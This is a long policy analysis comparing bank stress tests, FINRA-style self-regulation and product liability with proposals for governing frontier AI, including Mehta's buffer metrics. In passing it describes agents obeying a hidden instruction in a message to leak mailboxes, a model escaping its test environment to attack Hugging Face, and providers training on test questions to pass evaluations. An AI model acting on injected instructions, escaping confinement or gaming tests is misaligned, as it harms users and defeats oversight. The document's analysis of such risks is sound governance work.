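A stress test examines only the scenarios its designers thought to include. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. It had lost heavily on bonds because interest rates had risen, but the Fed's recent scenarios had assumed that rates would fall in a recession. The bank had also grown so quickly that it had not yet taken the Fed's test.

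Reverse stress testing, which British regulators have required of larger banks since 2010, starts from failure and works back to its causes. The bank in the example would reach the 4.5% minimum after losing $75 billion, so its staff look for combinations of events that could cause losses of that size. They might find that losing 10% on $300 billion of mortgages, 15% on $200 billion of commercial property loans and $15 billion on a trading partner's collapse would add up to that amount. They then ask whether one event could cause all three losses. They also look for ways the bank could fail without large losses, such as a rush of withdrawals.

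M's provider could use the same method without any capital ratio. Suppose it starts with M's agents leaking a million subscribers' mailboxes. For that to happen, the agents must obey an instruction hidden in a message, the provider's filter must let the outgoing mail through, and its staff must notice late. If the leak spreads at 50,000 mailboxes an hour, the provider has two hours to stop it before 100,000 people are affected. The exercise therefore produces a deadline, rather than the probability a nuclear engineer would get from a fault tree. The provider can then check whether anyone on duty on a Sunday night has the authority to switch off the agents.

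### Losses that do not add up

A mortgage default, a bad trade and a fine for fraud all reduce a bank's capital by the amount lost. The Fed can therefore add these losses and compare the total with the same $120 billion. The bank's shareholders also take the first losses, so the damage appears in the accounts that supervisors already read.

When M gives a patient bad advice or helps a thief, the loss falls on someone other than the provider. The provider loses money only if the victim sues or customers leave. Its finances could therefore look excellent in a scenario that harms millions of people.

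A regulator could try to convert the harms into dollars. The US Department of Transportation already values a life saved at more than $13 million when it decides which safety measures are worth their cost. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe equates 50 victims with $1 billion in property damage, which implies about $20 million per victim. Such rates are usable for deaths and thefts, but there is no accepted rate for a million leaked mailboxes, thousands of unfairly rejected job applicants, or a system that its developer can no longer control.

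A bank may offset riskier property loans with safer company loans because a dollar lost on either is the same dollar. Even with an agreed rate for converting different AI harms into a common measure, a single risk total would let a provider offset a weaker safeguard against biological weapons with a better one against credit card fraud. Most people would want a separate limit for each, which would not require a common measure.

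Supervisors avoid this difficulty when they test how well banks themselves would withstand trouble caused by AI. The Bank of England plans work of this kind for 2027, and Barr gave a speech on the subject in November 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. Suppose the bank in the example has lent $40 billion to companies that build data centres, and it loses 30% of that in a scenario where demand for AI collapses. The $12 billion loss lowers its ratio by 1.2 points. Supervisors can run such a scenario on their existing models, but it measures the bank's safety, not M's.

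### What would serve as capital

Capital is useful because it covers losses from any cause, including unforeseen ones. A bank that runs short can rebuild it by selling shares or keeping its profits. The closest equivalent for an AI provider would be cash set aside to compensate victims, but cash cannot recall a stolen model or undo a death. Safeguards work before harm occurs, but each protects only against particular dangers. For example, cutting an agent off from the internet limits what it can attack but does little to stop an employee from selling the model's weights.

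The most detailed attempt to find a substitute is Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (July 2026). Macro-prudential rules protect the financial system as a whole rather than one bank at a time. The paper adapts six mechanisms from Basel III, the international banking standards written after the 2008 crisis, for AI models that developers run internally, which most product rules don't cover.

In Mehta's scheme, a developer "posts" a buffer by accepting more testing, more independent audits and tighter limits on what a model may do. The size of the buffer depends on three quantities.

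Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how far the damage could spread if a model behaved badly:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's training compute, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly people have tried to make the model misbehave:

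CRTH = Σ hᵢ × ιᵢ × αᵢ

For each group of testers i, h is the hours worked, ι is a weight for independence from the developer, and α is a weight for access. α is 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals and 0.2 for those who can only send it ordinary requests.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently a model refuses dangerous requests, follows policy and uses its tools with restraint when testers put it under pressure or give it unfamiliar tasks.

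Mehta works through an invented Model X, a research agent with about 400 users inside a large laboratory. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Quantity | How Model X scores | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAR | 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25; at the top of the estimated ranges, 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | Top tier |
| CRTH | 360 from the laboratory's own testers, 196 from contractors and 32 from a national institute, making 588 weighted hours out of 1,680 worked | 1,000 | Under-tested |
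| ARS | 0.62 | 0.75 | Too brittle |

The tightening rule uses the top of each range, so a laboratory that discloses little about its model gets a higher ECAR. Model X reaches the top tier only for this reason. The tier sets the thresholds for the other two quantities, and a shortfall in either raises the buffer. Model X therefore loses most of its outside network access and its permission to write code into the company's automated software pipeline, at least until an independent audit. The laboratory cannot give it more users or tools, and outside evaluators must test it before anyone reconsiders its tier.

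The base buffer is set from recent measurements, taken over a window of weeks to a few quarters. If a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold for a dangerous capability, controls tighten immediately. Buffers also rise across the industry when a Capability Surge Index climbs. The index tracks growth in total ECAR across the most important laboratories, along with dangerous-capability results and progress on benchmarks. A government coordinator would have to respond to the index publicly but could use judgement, as bank regulators do when lending grows much faster than the economy. Buffers would loosen in quieter periods, which Mehta thinks would help the scheme survive changes of government.

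### What the scores miss

ECAR has the form of a risk-weighted total, but it is still measured in arithmetic operations. The formula multiplies training compute by two fractions, A and R, so it can only lower the number and cannot correct for compute being a weak sign of danger. Even if M were the most autonomous and widely used model in the world, with A and R both at 1, its ECAR would be 2.3 × 10^25, less than half the top-tier threshold.

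Another problem is that the scales are relative. If the leading laboratory made its agent twice as autonomous, Model X's autonomy factor would drop from 0.70 to about 0.35 and its ECAR would halve, even though Model X had not changed. If every laboratory doubled its agents' autonomy at once, none of the factors would change. So ECAR would not reflect the industry-wide build-up that Mehta designed the scheme to detect, and the coordinator would have to rely on the benchmark results in the index.

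Reach is hardest to score for a model that breaks out of its confinement. The model that attacked Hugging Face was supposed to stay inside a test environment, so an assessor would have given it an R near zero. Mehta partly anticipates this by setting a small minimum R for highly capable models. If that minimum were 0.01, a model with the compute of Model X and full autonomy would score 3 × 10^24, still far below the top tier. The coordinator would raise the score when the model's reach changed, which here would be after the escape.

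The hours are easier to measure but also easy to accumulate. At Mehta's weight of 0.3 for a laboratory's own staff, 3,334 hours of internal testing, less than two people's work for a year, would clear the threshold of 1,000 without any outside tester. The hours also count the same whether the testers find nothing or something alarming. The weights for access are more useful. The national institute's 80 hours count as 32 because it could use the model only through an interface, and publishing both figures would show how little some outside evaluations involve.

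Mehta anticipates much of this criticism. Auditors cannot check capability on a balance sheet, no market continuously prices a laboratory's risk, and no central bank can rescue the public if the safeguards fail. Mehta accepts that the metrics are "estimates layered on estimates" and could give false assurance, but argues that a pilot would calibrate them and could prove them wrong. This justifies collecting the numbers but not yet tying legal limits to them.

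### Scenarios without past crises

The Fed bases its scenarios on historical data, and in 2009 it could start from the existing recession and assume a worse one. Its loss models also rest on decades of records of who defaulted and when. An AI regulator would have one escape by an OpenAI model, a collection of frauds and cyberattacks, and many plausible stories. The Fed can also make a scenario harsher by raising unemployment from 10% to 12%, but an AI regulator would have no comparable figure for the severity of a bad month for M.

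Historical data does not guarantee a good stress scenario either. Before 2008, a federal agency tested Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guaranteed much of America's mortgage debt. The agency had published its model and then barely updated it, and its scenarios did not capture how house prices and mortgage defaults would move together. Both companies passed the tests, but the government took them over in 2008 and put in $191 billion.

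Scenarios can be useful even when regulators don't base requirements on them. From 2022 the Fed ran extra scenarios that had no effect on banks' capital, including recession combined with inflation, and the failure of large nonbank financial firms. Mehta proposes similar exercises for AI laboratories in which, for example, an insider tries to steal an internal agent or a supplier's compromised software enters the training process. Observers would measure how long the laboratory took to notice and respond. The number of hours is a modest measure, but people can check it and compare it from year to year.

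Kathryn Judge's study for Microsoft describes another practice that could transfer to AI. Banks also run stress tests with their own tools, which help supervisors see how well a bank understands its risks. A supervisor could ask M's provider to predict how often attackers of a given skill will get past its safeguards, before an outside team tests them. If the provider predicts one success in 10,000 attempts and the team succeeds once in 200, the provider has underestimated the success rate by a factor of fifty. The supervisor can act on that gap even if neither number predicts what criminals will do.

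### Publishing the test

Firms adapt to tests that affect their profits. Barr recounts that in the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But a bank would have had to keep renewing them, and the price would have become prohibitive in a real downturn.

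Banks have also used their own risk models to shrink their risk-weighted assets. If the bank in the example cut its total from $1,000 billion to $500 billion this way, its ratio would double to 24% without new capital. The latest version of Basel III therefore requires the total to be at least 72.5% of what the standard weights give. For this bank the minimum is $725 billion, so its ratio could be no higher than 16.6%. Mehta proposes copying this rule with standard tables for autonomy and reach, and having laboratories publish both their own score and the standard one.

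Until recently the Fed limited such gaming partly by keeping the details of its models private. In December 2024 bank trade associations sued, complaining that the opaque models made banks' capital requirements volatile (Hintze, 2026). In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish every model's equations and coefficients, and to take public comments on each year's scenario and on any significant change to a model. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the programme had always suffered from "limited transparency" and lacked a meaningful appeals process (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

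The banks' complaint was reasonable, because if a hidden change in a model raises the example bank's buffer by half a point, the bank needs $5 billion more capital and cannot find out whether the Fed made a mistake. Aiken and colleagues add that disclosing the models may let outsiders improve them and could help banks plan. They concede that banks might then all come to rely on the Fed's view of risk, which the memo calls a "model monoculture", and that the Fed might be slow to correct a model while dangers build up.

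Barr was the only governor to vote against the proposals. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that banks would object to every assumption that raised their requirements and stay silent about those that were too generous, so the test would weaken over time. He noted that once the Fed had published its models, it could not make them secret again. He calculated that changes to three of the models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion. The Fed expected a change to another model to offset most of that, but Barr doubted the offset would last.

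In February 2026 the Fed froze the buffers until 2027, when it could use models revised after public comment. Barr dissented again, in his *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), because the frozen buffers rested on out-of-date results. In an April letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters urged the Fed to withdraw the proposals. In June the largest banks' combined capital fell less in the test than in any year since the 2020 reform (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). Barr had already called the proposed 2026 scenario mild by past standards, so the smaller drop could reflect stronger banks, an easier test or both.

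The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September by six votes to one. From 2028 it will average each bank's last two results, so a bank whose capital ratio falls by 3.1 points in one year's test and 4.5 in the next will need a buffer of 3.8%. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the Fed expects this to halve the yearly swings without materially changing overall requirements. It also quotes Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the pressure group Better Markets, who calls the exercise "increasingly hollow" and would keep it as a flexible way to find weaknesses but stop using it to set capital.

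AI developers could exploit a published test far more easily than banks can. A bank that knows the scenario must still buy contracts or change its loans. M's provider could train M on the test questions in an afternoon, and M might then answer them perfectly but fail on slightly different ones. Published questions also end up in the training data of other models unintentionally. Under its new calendar, the Fed publishes a scenario in October and finalizes it by mid-February. On that schedule, the provider would have replaced M four times before the test was final.

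Complete secrecy also causes problems, as Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department showed. A regulator could publish the dangers it tests for, the method and the pass mark, while keeping the questions secret and changing them often. If a provider disputed a result, independent reviewers could examine the questions in private.

Barr would instead set banks' buffers by fixed rules and use the stress tests only to inform supervisors, which he says would remove the legal case for publishing the models. But requirements would fit each bank less closely. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, replied that his plan would "abandon" the move towards openness, Banking Dive reports. For AI, where nobody yet knows how to turn a test result into the right amount of safeguards, his plan looks better than the one the Fed adopted. Under it, every large AI provider would have the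 same basic duties on security and evaluation, and a bad result in a secret exercise would lead to an investigation rather than an automatic penalty.

### Looking at the whole sector

The Fed applies one scenario to all the large banks at once, so it can compare their losses and add them up. Barr points out that this still leaves out contagion, the way one bank's trouble makes another's worse. An AI regulator could start by testing every large provider's models on the same day with the same new technique for getting past safeguards, and recording which models failed and how long each company took to fix them.

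No provider can learn this alone. Suppose the technique works on M and three of its four main rivals, and their providers all use the same outside software to connect their agents to web browsers. Each provider would have treated the failure as its own fault and fixed it separately, but the regulator can go to the software's maker. A hospital that keeps a rival model as a backup for M would also learn that both could fail together.

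Mehta's early-warning system would look for such patterns continuously. Laboratories, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, thefts and failures of control to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would pass the reports to expert groups with plans prepared in advance, and would look for signs of a shared cause, such as the same attack succeeding at two laboratories or several laboratories using the same cloud company. Mehta suggests the Commerce Department for the American version. Neither of the two offices named in the paper can require reports, so the system would begin as a voluntary pilot.

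Mehta acknowledges that a government could use such a body's reports to pressure laboratories it disliked or to demand hidden access to their models. The scheme would therefore restrict by law what officials may do with the information, keep model weights and users' data out of the reports, and expire unless legislators renewed it. The work may also take a long time. Bank supervisors needed decades of regular reporting before they could measure how closely banks were connected.

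A plan for switching off a widely used model would help sooner. Large banks must write "living wills" that explain how they could fail without bringing down others, and Mehta proposes an equivalent for AI. Anthropic's sudden shutdown of two models in June 2026 left no time to move customers gradually to something else. M's provider could list the customers who depend on M for urgent work, such as the clinic that uses it to draft medical notes, and name a replacement for each to use. The regulator could then test the plan by having the provider switch M off for an hour.

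## Industry-run regulators modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by brokerage firms, is the first-line regulator of American stockbrokers. In 2026 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US Treasury secretary all backed some version of it for AI, partly because such a body could hire engineers whom a government agency cannot afford. FINRA's power depends on brokers needing its permission every day they work, but a company that trains a model and publishes the weights needs permission at most once.

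### How FINRA polices brokers

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government supervisor, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). With few exceptions, a firm that trades shares or bonds for the public must join, and its brokers must register and pass exams. More than 3,000 firms belong, and their fees fund it.

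To make a rule, FINRA sends a draft to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and has up to 240 days to approve or reject it. An approved rule binds every member. FINRA's examiners then go through firms' books, emails and customer complaints. If they find that a broker has been buying and selling a pensioner's shares every week to earn commission, FINRA can negotiate a settlement or bring charges before a panel, usually made up of one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or bar the broker and expel the firm. The broker can appeal to a FINRA council, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

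FINRA regulates the brokers who sell shares, mostly by checking what they have already done. It does not decide whether a company's shares are good enough to sell. A "FINRA for AI" that tested each model before release would therefore be organised like FINRA, but its main job would be to decide whether a product can go on the market, as drug regulators do.

The electricity grid has a similar body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises. Utilities founded NERC in 1968, after a large blackout, and for decades its standards were voluntary. Congress made them compulsory in 2005, two years after another blackout cut power to about 50 million people.

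### The proposals of 2026

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) recounts that he first suggested the idea in April, and that in June Google published a framework that adopted the FINRA structure and called the new body a "FARO". Under Google's version, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

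Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued for a regulator modelled on FINRA in a personal essay on 14 July. Industry would pay for it and the federal government would oversee it, with a board of independent technical experts. Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's reprint, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the plan aimed to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies annoyed by the government's improvised restrictions in June. The report did not specify which tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

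Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

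In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The working group's possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, the former White House adviser who had ruled out an "FDA for AI" in July.

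### Where the matter stands

The government has not created an industry-run regulator for AI. On 29 September President Trump instead announced a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) quotes him calling for "tremendous self-regulation". The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and reviews by an independent committee of each company's board. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing them.

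The accord set no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January 2027. The auditors have no deadline to finish and no common standard to apply.

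*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways. But the accord relies on companies to act on what their own staff find. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its model broke into Hugging Face.

| Scheme | Who must join | Who sits on the board | Who supervises | What follows a failure |
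|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Nearly all firms that trade securities for the public | 12 public governors and 10 from industry | SEC | Fines, suspension or expulsion for breaking rules; no test of products |
| Thomas | Companies with a model trained on 10^26 FLOP or more; foreign firms must comply but cannot vote | Governors elected by members, and two or three more independents than that | A new agency in the Commerce Department | The model stays off the market until it passes; larger penalties come from the supervisor |
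| Google and Hassabis | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first | Independent technical experts, in Hassabis's essay | Federal government | Review eventually becomes a condition of US release |
| Bessent's plan | Leading developers; details unsettled | Unsettled | SEC | Unsettled |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided; Meta and many open-source developers probably outside the first round | Undecided | Nobody in government | Powers not announced |
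| White House accord | Nobody; six companies signed | No joint board | A White House task force agreed the dates but has no stated powers | No penalty |

### When a model fails

Only Thomas explains in any detail what would happen after a failed test. Testing would cover models that a developer uses only internally as well as those for sale. If testers found that a new model gave a novice too much help in attacking computer networks, and the developer accepted the finding, it would repair the model and try again. If it objected, the two sides would look for a settlement, and would go to a formal hearing only if they deadlocked. The developer could then appeal to the body's board, the supervisor and a federal court. The body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests or stricter monitoring, and leave suspensions and heavy fines to the supervisor.

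This division comes partly from American constitutional law. Courts do not let private bodies exercise government power without a public agency in control, so SRO rules need a supervisor's approval before they take effect. The same principle limits punishment, and in 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that ordered a company to switch off a deployed model might also have to wait for its supervisor, and the delay would matter more if someone were using the model to attack a hospital in the meantime.

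The supervisor will also be a political appointee. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the heads of agencies that had been independent. Thomas therefore relies on the body's own board for independence. Board members would serve overlapping terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, doubts that any regulator answering to a federal official can be independent, and prefers the model of international accounting standards. The body that writes them began in 1973 as a professional club. In 2001 its board became separate from the industry that paid for it, and members gave up their jobs at firms. Securities regulators later gained a veto over appointments but no control over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the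 standards. But companies follow them because public authorities make them a condition of selling shares, so the model still needs a government to compel companies that would not join voluntarily.

### A regulator with a handful of members

FINRA's ten industry governors represent more than 3,000 firms, from Wall Street banks to two-person offices, whose interests often differ. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so all the members of an AI body could meet in one room.

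Thomas thinks rivalry would help, because each developer wants its competitors inspected and some firm will always gain from enforcing a given rule. This works when a rule hurts some members more than others, but not when all of them profit from the same lapse, as happened at FINRA's predecessor.

In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but in 1994 two economists showed that for many large stocks they almost never used odd eighths. A dealer would buy a share at $20 and sell it at $20.25 instead of $20.125, so an investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares lost $250 to the dealer instead of $125. NASD, the dealers' association that later became FINRA, was supposed to police them but did not. The SEC censured it in 1996, and members of the public gained a majority on its board. In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry have the majority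 again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026).

An AI body could copy FINRA's public majority and still struggle to fill those seats. Under Thomas's plan, an independent governor needs the support of most industry governors as well as most independent ones. If the board had five industry seats and eight independent ones, three industry governors could block every candidate with a reputation for strictness. The supervisor could veto candidates but could not install any. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, and his method would probably find them but exclude the industry's toughest critics.

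Members also gain influence by funding the regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. It recommends that industry pay for shared testing equipment, but that no AI company fund the work of defining "safe". Thomas would tax computing providers, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would dilute any one developer's influence, but less than it seems to, because Google is both a developer and one of the largest sellers of computing.

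Steele (2026), writing for the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, would give self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role beside public oversight. The Nasdaq case supports this, since outside researchers and the government had to expose what the members all knew.

### When safety rules look like a cartel

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promised one another not to release a model until it had passed their joint tests, a customer or an excluded rival could claim that the agreement was illegal. FINRA's members have some protection because Congress created the scheme and the SEC supervises its rules, but the planned Standards Authority would have no such supervisor.

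Courts have punished companies for misusing private standards. In 1980, American steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote a widely used safety code and vote against allowing plastic pipe for electrical wiring. The plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued one of the steel companies and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The steel companies had argued that plastic was dangerous in a fire, and a body of closed-model providers could similarly argue, perhaps correctly, that open weights are dangerous. 李 reports that some people in the industry already fear the new authority will put up a barrier to open-source developers.

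Thomas proposes that Congress create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability. Even without these protections, companies could safely take some steps, such as publishing a common method for measuring how well their safeguards work. Agreeing to hold back a product carries the most legal risk but would also prevent the most harm.

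### A broker's licence and a developer's weights

FINRA can find its members because brokers advertise for customers, hold their money and report their trades. If FINRA bars a broker, other member firms may not employ that person, and the public can look up the reason. An expelled firm's customers still own their shares and can move them to another broker. Expulsion ends the conduct FINRA objected to, so the threat of it persuades most members to comply.

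A start-up could train a model large enough to make membership compulsory, publish the weights and close a month later. Expelling it would achieve nothing, since it would have no later products to lose. The regulator would have to act before publication, when it might not know that the model existed.

Membership lists are also unstable for other reasons. Like the first FRONTIER Act, Thomas's threshold would leave out the fictional model M, so its provider might never join even though M has many users. Thomas would let the supervisor designate smaller developers individually, but mainly to catch companies plainly set up to evade the rules. The planned Standards Authority began with three companies, and five days after news of it broke, the White House accord had six signatories. Meta signed the accord but was probably not one of the original three companies.

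For open-weight models, Thomas moves the duty from the developer to whoever deploys the model. The supervisor would keep a register of models that had passed publicly funded tests, and companies could use only those. Each company would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or add dangerous abilities. A hospital would take that seriously, but an inspector could not easily check it. Harmless training on medical notes also changes the weights, and only new tests would show whether the model still refused harmful requests. People running the model at home would probably never hear of the register.

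Foreign models raise a similar difficulty. Thomas would bar American cloud companies, resellers and deployers from offering a foreign model unless the body had certified its US version. He accepts that a determined individual could still get the model, but argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. That may be true of risks such as bad medical advice or leaked data, but the ban is a poor defence against a criminal looking for a model without safeguards, who will not get it through a business.

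Thomas would not let foreign developers join, because Congress would never allow a Chinese company to vote on American rules or help test another firm's hacking tools. Foreign developers would therefore be subject to rules they had no say in, as foreign firms selling in any country normally are. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. Thomas agrees with Google that the lasting answer is for each country to test its own companies' models and recognise the others' approvals. That would still leave out any country that declined to take part.

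### Speed, pay and knowledge

Supporters of an industry-run body argue that a government agency would do the job less well. Legal scholar Kevin Frazier thinks existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging developers' remedies (paper featured in *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

The easiest advantage of an industry-run regulator to defend is that it could pay more than the government. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, which is more than Congress pays civil servants. Two hundred such engineers would cost $200 million a year, or 0.1% of companies' spending on computing if that spending were $200 billion a year. Developers would also lend staff to the committees that draft rules. These people would know which tests a model can cheat on, but they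 would return to employers who might prefer to keep that knowledge from others.

Thomas also proposes that developers' safety officers hold a licence from the body before they sign off an evaluation. This is closer to a broker's position than compulsory membership is. An engineer who signed a false report could lose the right to do that job anywhere in the industry, whereas a company that publishes its weights may have nothing further to lose.

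The claim about speed is weaker. Because the supervisor must approve every rule, a draft could wait 240 days, as FINRA's sometimes do, and M's provider would release eight versions in that time. To speed things up, Thomas would let the supervisor set a deadline for a rule and write its own if the body failed to deliver. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order a new grid standard, but he notes that it cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response. Google's 30-day review would be quicker, and M's provider could test next month's version while it sold the current one. Security repairs would need an exception, or every customer would run a model with a known flaw for a month.

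The body's examiners would also learn things that brokers' examiners never do, because a successful test of a model's hacking ability shows how to carry out an attack. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with early access to every company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

### Voluntary private governance

Dean Ball, Ramakrishnan's co-author on the proposal for company-based regulation, had suggested a looser arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license several private bodies, and developers could choose whether to join one. A developer that met its body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. If a body became careless, the government could withdraw its licence, and its members would lose their protection.

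Ball's plan needs no agreement on who counts as a frontier developer, because companies would volunteer. Several bodies could try different tests, whereas a single regulator might settle on a bad one. But developers would choose who judged them, so a body could attract members by being lenient, as rating agencies did when they competed for banks' business. The threat of losing its licence might restrain a body, if the government was willing to expose every member to lawsuits because of one member's failure.

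Legal protection is also worth most to companies with money to lose. M's provider, with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, would probably join and accept regular audits. A start-up with no money and a model ready to publish would have little reason to join. Compulsory membership would bring it in only if a regulator found it before it released the weights.

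## Product liability and insurance after harm has occurred

Liability law determines who pays after someone gets hurt. It doesn't depend on membership lists, licences or prior approval, so it applies even to a company that no regulator has noticed, provided a victim sues. A company that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to prevent them. But a court must be able to trace the harm to the company, and the company must have enough money to pay. AI makes the cause of ordinary injuries hard to trace, and the worst harms people fear would cost more than most developers own.

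### Strict liability and the three kinds of defect

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to prove that the company was careless. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if it took care. American courts adopted the rule for products in the 1960s, beginning with a California case about a power tool that threw a piece of wood at its user's head. The judges reasoned that a maker can test its products and spread the cost of accidents over all its customers through the price, while an injured customer can do neither.

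The victim still has to show a defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's design, as when one soda bottle in 100,000 has a hidden crack. It has a design defect if the design itself is unsafe, as when the drawings call for glass that is too thin. It has a warning defect if the maker fails to mention a danger that users could have avoided had they known.

Every server running the fictional model M uses the same weights, so no copy is defective in the way a cracked bottle is, but M's answers vary. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two people who type the same question may get different advice. If three conversations in 100,000 go badly wrong, the victims are in much the same position as the customer with the cracked bottle. A court that treated the bad answer as a manufacturing defect would make the provider pay without asking whether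 a better design existed. The provider would reply that it designed M to vary its answers and that M worked as designed. Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases have mostly relied on design and warning claims instead of alleging a manufacturing defect.

American states use two tests for defective design, and California accepts either. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if the maker could have adopted a safer design that was worth its cost.

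Suppose a victim's lawyer proposes that a second, smaller model should check every conversation with M for signs that the user is planning suicide. M has 50 million conversations a day. At a hundredth of a cent per conversation, the check costs $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year. If it prevents one death a year, and a court values a life at the $13 million that the US Department of Transportation uses, the provider should have installed it. At one cent per conversation, the check costs $182 million a year and has to prevent about 14 deaths. A jury would also have to weigh the checker's mistakes. If it wrongly interrupts one conversation in 1,000, 50,000 people a day get a crisis line's number when they wanted help with an essay or a song lyric.

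The risk-utility test is easier to apply to M than to many products, because plaintiffs can compare M with rival models and with its own earlier versions. The consumer-expectations test works less well because people have no settled idea of how safe a chatbot should be several hours into a conversation, whereas they know roughly how safe a ladder should be.

### The American chatbot cases

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company.

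In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, but Conway was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed a claim against Google as a component supplier to proceed.

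In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle, on undisclosed terms, with Garcia and with families who had brought similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review the ruling, which does not bind other judges.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, concerns a general-purpose chatbot. Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT, at first for schoolwork. His parents allege that ChatGPT's design encouraged emotional dependence, that it discussed methods of suicide with him, and that OpenAI's own systems flagged hundreds of his messages but no one intervened. They later alleged that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules on conversations about suicide before release.

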